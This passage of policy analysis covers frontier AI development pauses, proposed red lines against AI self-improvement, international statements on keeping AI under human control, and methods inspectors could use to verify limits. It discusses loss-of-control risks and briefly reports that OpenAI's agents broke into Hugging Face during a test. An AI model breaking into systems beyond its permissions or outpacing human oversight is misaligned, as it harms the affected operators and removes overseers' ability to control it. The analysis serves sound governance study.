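Companies had already slowed some of their work before Amodei proposed a law. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, as quoted in Tech Trenches.

OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks in the summer, before releasing the model to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards. In September, the company again paused training of its most capable models. By early December it had released a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz reviews in *AI #197*.

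In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident caused the delay. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it is better at detecting misuse.

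Anthropic used the time mainly for security. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following, UA.News reports. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the weights harder to steal. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times.

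Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, while Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so small because Anthropic continues its smaller experiments and can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November. The engineers' move from capabilities to safety may matter more than the postponement, because it slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work.

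Outsiders can't check the original date for pretraining. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and had listed the delay as a risk. Tech Trenches notes that after the share sale, the same delay was presented as evidence of leadership on safety. Its author still believes the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

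Other leaders have supported pacing in general terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Meta signed the White House accord that month, but the accord's published terms do not limit the speed of research.

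OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. They suggested perplexity as one way to measure progress. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal includes no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Amodei's 60-day waiting period is easier to turn into law because its length is specified, but a limit on AI capabilities could prevent dangers that a wait would only postpone.

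## International red lines and statements by governments

A red line would ban some kinds of self-improvement altogether, whereas a waiting period only delays a company's use of each new model for AI research. Scientists from China and Western countries proposed such a red line at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. Governments have since made joint statements about keeping AI under control, but the one that more than 20 leaders signed in September 2026 doesn't mention self-improvement.

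### What the Beijing red line permits

The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series for senior AI scientists. The participants proposed several red lines, including one on autonomous replication or improvement. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes it in two forms. In the shorter form, an AI system must not copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". In the longer one, which matches the original statement, it must not even "be able to" do so without human "approval and assistance". The original also covers creating new AI systems with similar or greater abilities, so a model that trains its own successor counts as improving itself.

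The longer form is much stricter because it requires human assistance as well as approval, though the scientists didn't specify how much assistance. If approval were enough, an engineer could tell a model to build a better one and come back when it had finished. The words "be able to" also mean that a company would have to withhold the permissions or computing power its agents would need to start such a project by themselves, even if no agent had ever tried.

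The red line permits nearly everything that AI companies report doing now, as long as humans approve and assist. Only full recursive self-improvement would clearly cross it. The scientists did not specify who can give approval, how long it lasts, or whether that person must understand the work. If a manager could approve a whole year of work under an instruction as broad as "make the next model better", the red line would change very little.

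In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They included 10 Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, and to enforce the bans. They cited international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents.

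The call is broader than the Beijing red line but less specific, because it leaves governments to decide what to prohibit. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025) reports that the proposals around it include a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* also gives impersonating a human and self-replication as examples.

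A ban on self-replication would cover only part of the problem of AI that improves itself, because a research agent could design a much better model without copying itself. The ban would also apply to a program that copies itself onto a thousand computers without getting any better.

### The statement by 22 leaders

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch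 government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the statement's signatories at its launch, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The US and Chinese governments have the most influence over frontier developers.

The leaders don't mention self-improvement or automated research. They come closest when they report warnings that development "could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks", and when they insist that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control. They make three requests:

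1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

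The statement is not binding. The leaders want testing to be mandatory, but they ask companies to put it in their own protocols, and no signatory promises to pass a law. The statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Testing before deployment also would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

The proposed institution could do more about self-improvement if governments made a degree of research automation one of its thresholds, but they would first have to agree on a definition. The UN's scientific panel on AI could help. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the panel had just released a brief on the risks from loss of human control.

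A week later, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, asked for much more than the international institution the leaders had proposed. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, calls that proposal an excellent first step but wants countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. He attributes this demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Brakel also wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and he opposes any law that would shield AI companies from liability.

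Brakel names self-improvement directly, but he doesn't define it or specify who would decide that it had become safe. A limit on the "prosaic" kind would affect work that companies do every day, while full RSI doesn't exist yet. Governments could act on his demand for pressure on companies without waiting for a treaty, for example by making limits a condition of public contracts.

### Burnham's warning and the Manchester Compact

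Britain, absent from the September launch, made its own proposal on 30 November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question him, and warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control. He wants nations to unite behind the principle that people must always retain control over AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

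Burnham relied on advice from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), write that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but "remain highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also write that recursive self-improvement (RSI) without human involvement has "come a lot closer in recent months".

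Inc. Russia (2026) describes more of the letter's evidence. On average, each OpenAI researcher directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays per day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. At OpenAI's prices for outside customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. At Anthropic, AI plays a substantial part in more than 90% of research work, but the company has found no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

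AISI's directors also see a danger in partial automation. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect later models. But the directors acknowledge that shortages of computing power and data, and AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. Many of their figures come from the companies' own assessments.

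ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also reports AISI's own finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete had been doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026. This is stronger evidence of progress in hacking than in self-improvement, because a model can get better at breaking into computers without getting better at research.

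Burnham asked for international agreement on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI is a force for good in fields such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

None of the guardrails is a red line in the strict sense, because none prohibits a capability or specifies when a company has to stop. The guardrail on human intervention comes closest. A company would probably breach it if its AI changed its models faster than staff could follow, but inspectors would need a test for whether this was happening.

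AISI may supply part of the test through the proposed international standards it plans to publish before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, these standards will be voluntary and will cover monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management.

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026). The G20 has a clear advantage over the group that signed in September because both the United States and China are members. But the compact is still only a British proposal (Al Bayan, *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

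The G20's record suggests that its members can agree on general principles for AI. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 that found no language of competition or rivalry in the passages on AI. He takes this as evidence of real cooperation, but the members may instead have agreed by avoiding the subjects that divide them. The principles they adopted in 2019 are non-binding, whereas a limit on automated research would directly affect who leads in AI.

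President Trump has also dismissed the idea of guardrails. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until November 2027 to act. By then, if Todd's projection from Anthropic's data is right, AI will be close to doing nearly all of the company's research. Britain could take some steps sooner on its own. Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That could work for information companies can easily provide, but a company might withdraw from Britain rather than reveal its most valuable research.

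### China's framework and the talks with Washington

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024, warns that future AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and try to take control from people. The second edition, from September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its main principles.

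The framework and the Beijing red line both address replication, so the two governments would have a starting point if they discussed a red line. But the framework is guidance and doesn't limit how much AI research a company may hand over to AI.

Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised more talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement quoted by Reuters. The next exchange was due by November.

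The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Chinese government might take this for an attack by the United States. A quick explanation with technical details that Chinese experts could check might stop it from retaliating. But the channel deals with accidents after they happen, and neither it nor the dialogue limits automated research.

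### Where a line would fall now

Field and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what researchers think of red lines. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies or nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers described it as a risk that makes all the others worse. But they were divided over red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. This definition covers more than prohibitions, because the response could also be an investigation or stronger safeguards.

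Even researchers who supported red lines saw three difficulties:

- **Defining the line.** One forecasting researcher argued, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A score on a research test is easy to check, for example, but a company could pass it without speeding up or speed up without passing it.
- **Enforcing it.** A researcher at a frontier developer thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Self-improvement is also hard to separate from ordinary software, since even a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer, improves programs automatically.
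- **Choosing the time.** A line that comes too early could stop useful work, and one that comes too late is useless. Another frontier researcher expected that any threshold people set now would look "pretty silly" later.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring, so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed.

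The study is more useful for these arguments than for the share of participants who held each view, because the sample wasn't random, one author identified the themes alone, and the researchers used Claude to sort participants' views for the charts. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, which might have made some participants more willing to accept a red line and others more doubtful that anyone could still draw one.

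AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so any new line must either prohibit something that companies do now or fall somewhere beyond it:

| Possible red line | Has a company crossed it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of a developer's code | Yes, Anthropic had by May 2026 | It would prohibit a lot of harmless work |
| AI leads more than half of a developer's research | Anthropic hadn't by August 2026, when its figure was 26% | Companies rate themselves, and 51% is hardly more dangerous than 49% |
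| AI changes how a frontier model is trained, and nobody has approved that particular change | Outsiders can't tell | People may approve changes they don't understand |
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | No, according to Anthropic and OpenAI | It may be too late to respond |

The red line on unapproved changes seems the most promising. It resembles the Beijing red line but requires approval for each change instead of for a whole project. A company can build the rule into its agents' permissions in advance, and an inspector can check for the approvals.

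But the figures in AISI's letter show how easily approval could become meaningless. Agents do 48 hours of work per day for each OpenAI researcher, the equivalent of six eight-hour days. A researcher who spends two hours a day checking that work would have two and a half minutes for each hour of it. At the start of the year, when agents did about four hours of work per day, the same two hours of checking would have allowed 30 minutes for each hour of work.

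Some of the work may need little checking, and the researcher could concentrate on changes to training. Still, a rule that required only explicit approval would treat both situations alike. It would also need a condition such as the one in comprehension audits, that staff can explain the work without help from AI.

### The case for drawing a line anyway

A red line can be useful without matching the danger exactly, because a simple rule is harder for a company to argue its way around. One former employee of a frontier developer told Field and colleagues that a red line is "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Speed limits are also crude, since a careful driver at 80 km/h may be safer than a tired one at 60, but drivers and police both know what the limit is.

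A shared red line with inspections could also give two rival companies a reason to stop together when neither would stop alone. Transparency alone would let each company see what the other was doing, but in a race that might make both speed up.

The best answer to the worry about timing is to make the line temporary. Governments could agree that it expires after two years unless they renew it, so they wouldn't be stuck with a threshold that turned out to be harmless. The expiry date would give countries a chance to leave, and companies might prepare to speed up as it approached. But a temporary line would be much easier to accept than a permanent one while experts disagree so widely about the risk.

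Al Bayan points out that companies can develop a new model in months, while international agreements take longer to negotiate. Drafting an agreement now would therefore save time later, even if no government signed it yet.

The 2015 policy paper's objection that a ban would drive research elsewhere still applies, but it would be much weaker if both the United States and China accepted the red line.

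### What inspectors could and couldn't check

To enforce the line on unapproved changes, inspectors would have to find out four things:

1. where a country's advanced AI chips are
2. what those chips are doing
3. whether a person approved each change to how a frontier model is trained
4. whether that person understood the change.

The location of the chips is the easiest thing to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and governments could track chip sales. But a company could break the rule entirely inside a declared data centre, so governments would need to check more than location.

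The power meters that the Institute for Progress describes would probably not distinguish an AI agent that rewrites a company's training program from one that rewrites a bank's website, since both involve running a trained model.

Inspectors would therefore need records of the agents' work and a way to check that they were complete. They could compare the chip-hours recorded with the chip-hours available. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available a day. If the operator's records account for only 2.3 million, the gap is equivalent to about 4,200 chips running all day. Some chips will have been idle or broken, so inspectors would need to know how much unused time is normal. They could also rerun a sample of the recorded jobs.

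This method can't detect work on chips that inspectors don't know about. It could also miss a company that gives a forbidden job a harmless label, unless the sample happens to include that job and the inspector understands what the program does. And a new training method may come from experiments that use only a tiny part of a data centre's capacity.

Inspectors who read the records would also learn how a company trains its models. Anthropic didn't let METR publish much of its evidence, and it would be far more reluctant to let Chinese officials see such material. Chinese companies would have the same concern about American inspectors.

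Brakel and the Institute for Progress want governments to fund verification hardware. Ideally, this hardware would confirm that a company had kept to the agreed limits without revealing the company's methods, but no such system is mature yet.

Records of approval would be fairly simple to keep, but no device can show whether whoever approved a change understood it. Inspectors would have to interview staff, which would take time and give the inspectors even more access to secrets.

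Even national regulators can do little to check AI developers' compliance today. AISI warned in a letter that outsiders often can't check whether developers meet their own risk limits, according to Inc. Russia. The problem could get worse if companies release fewer of their best models. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and four expected a public release.

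The treaty banning biological weapons, which the Global Call cites as a precedent, took effect in 1975 with no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme for years. The treaty still made such weapons illegitimate, and most countries have never built them. But countries would have more reason to insist on inspections before signing a ban on automated AI research, because a country that secretly broke the ban could gain a lead over those that complied.

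Inspections also need people with the right skills. The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. Governments could train inspectors together and test inspection methods at data centres whose owners volunteer, before any company or country has to rely on the results.
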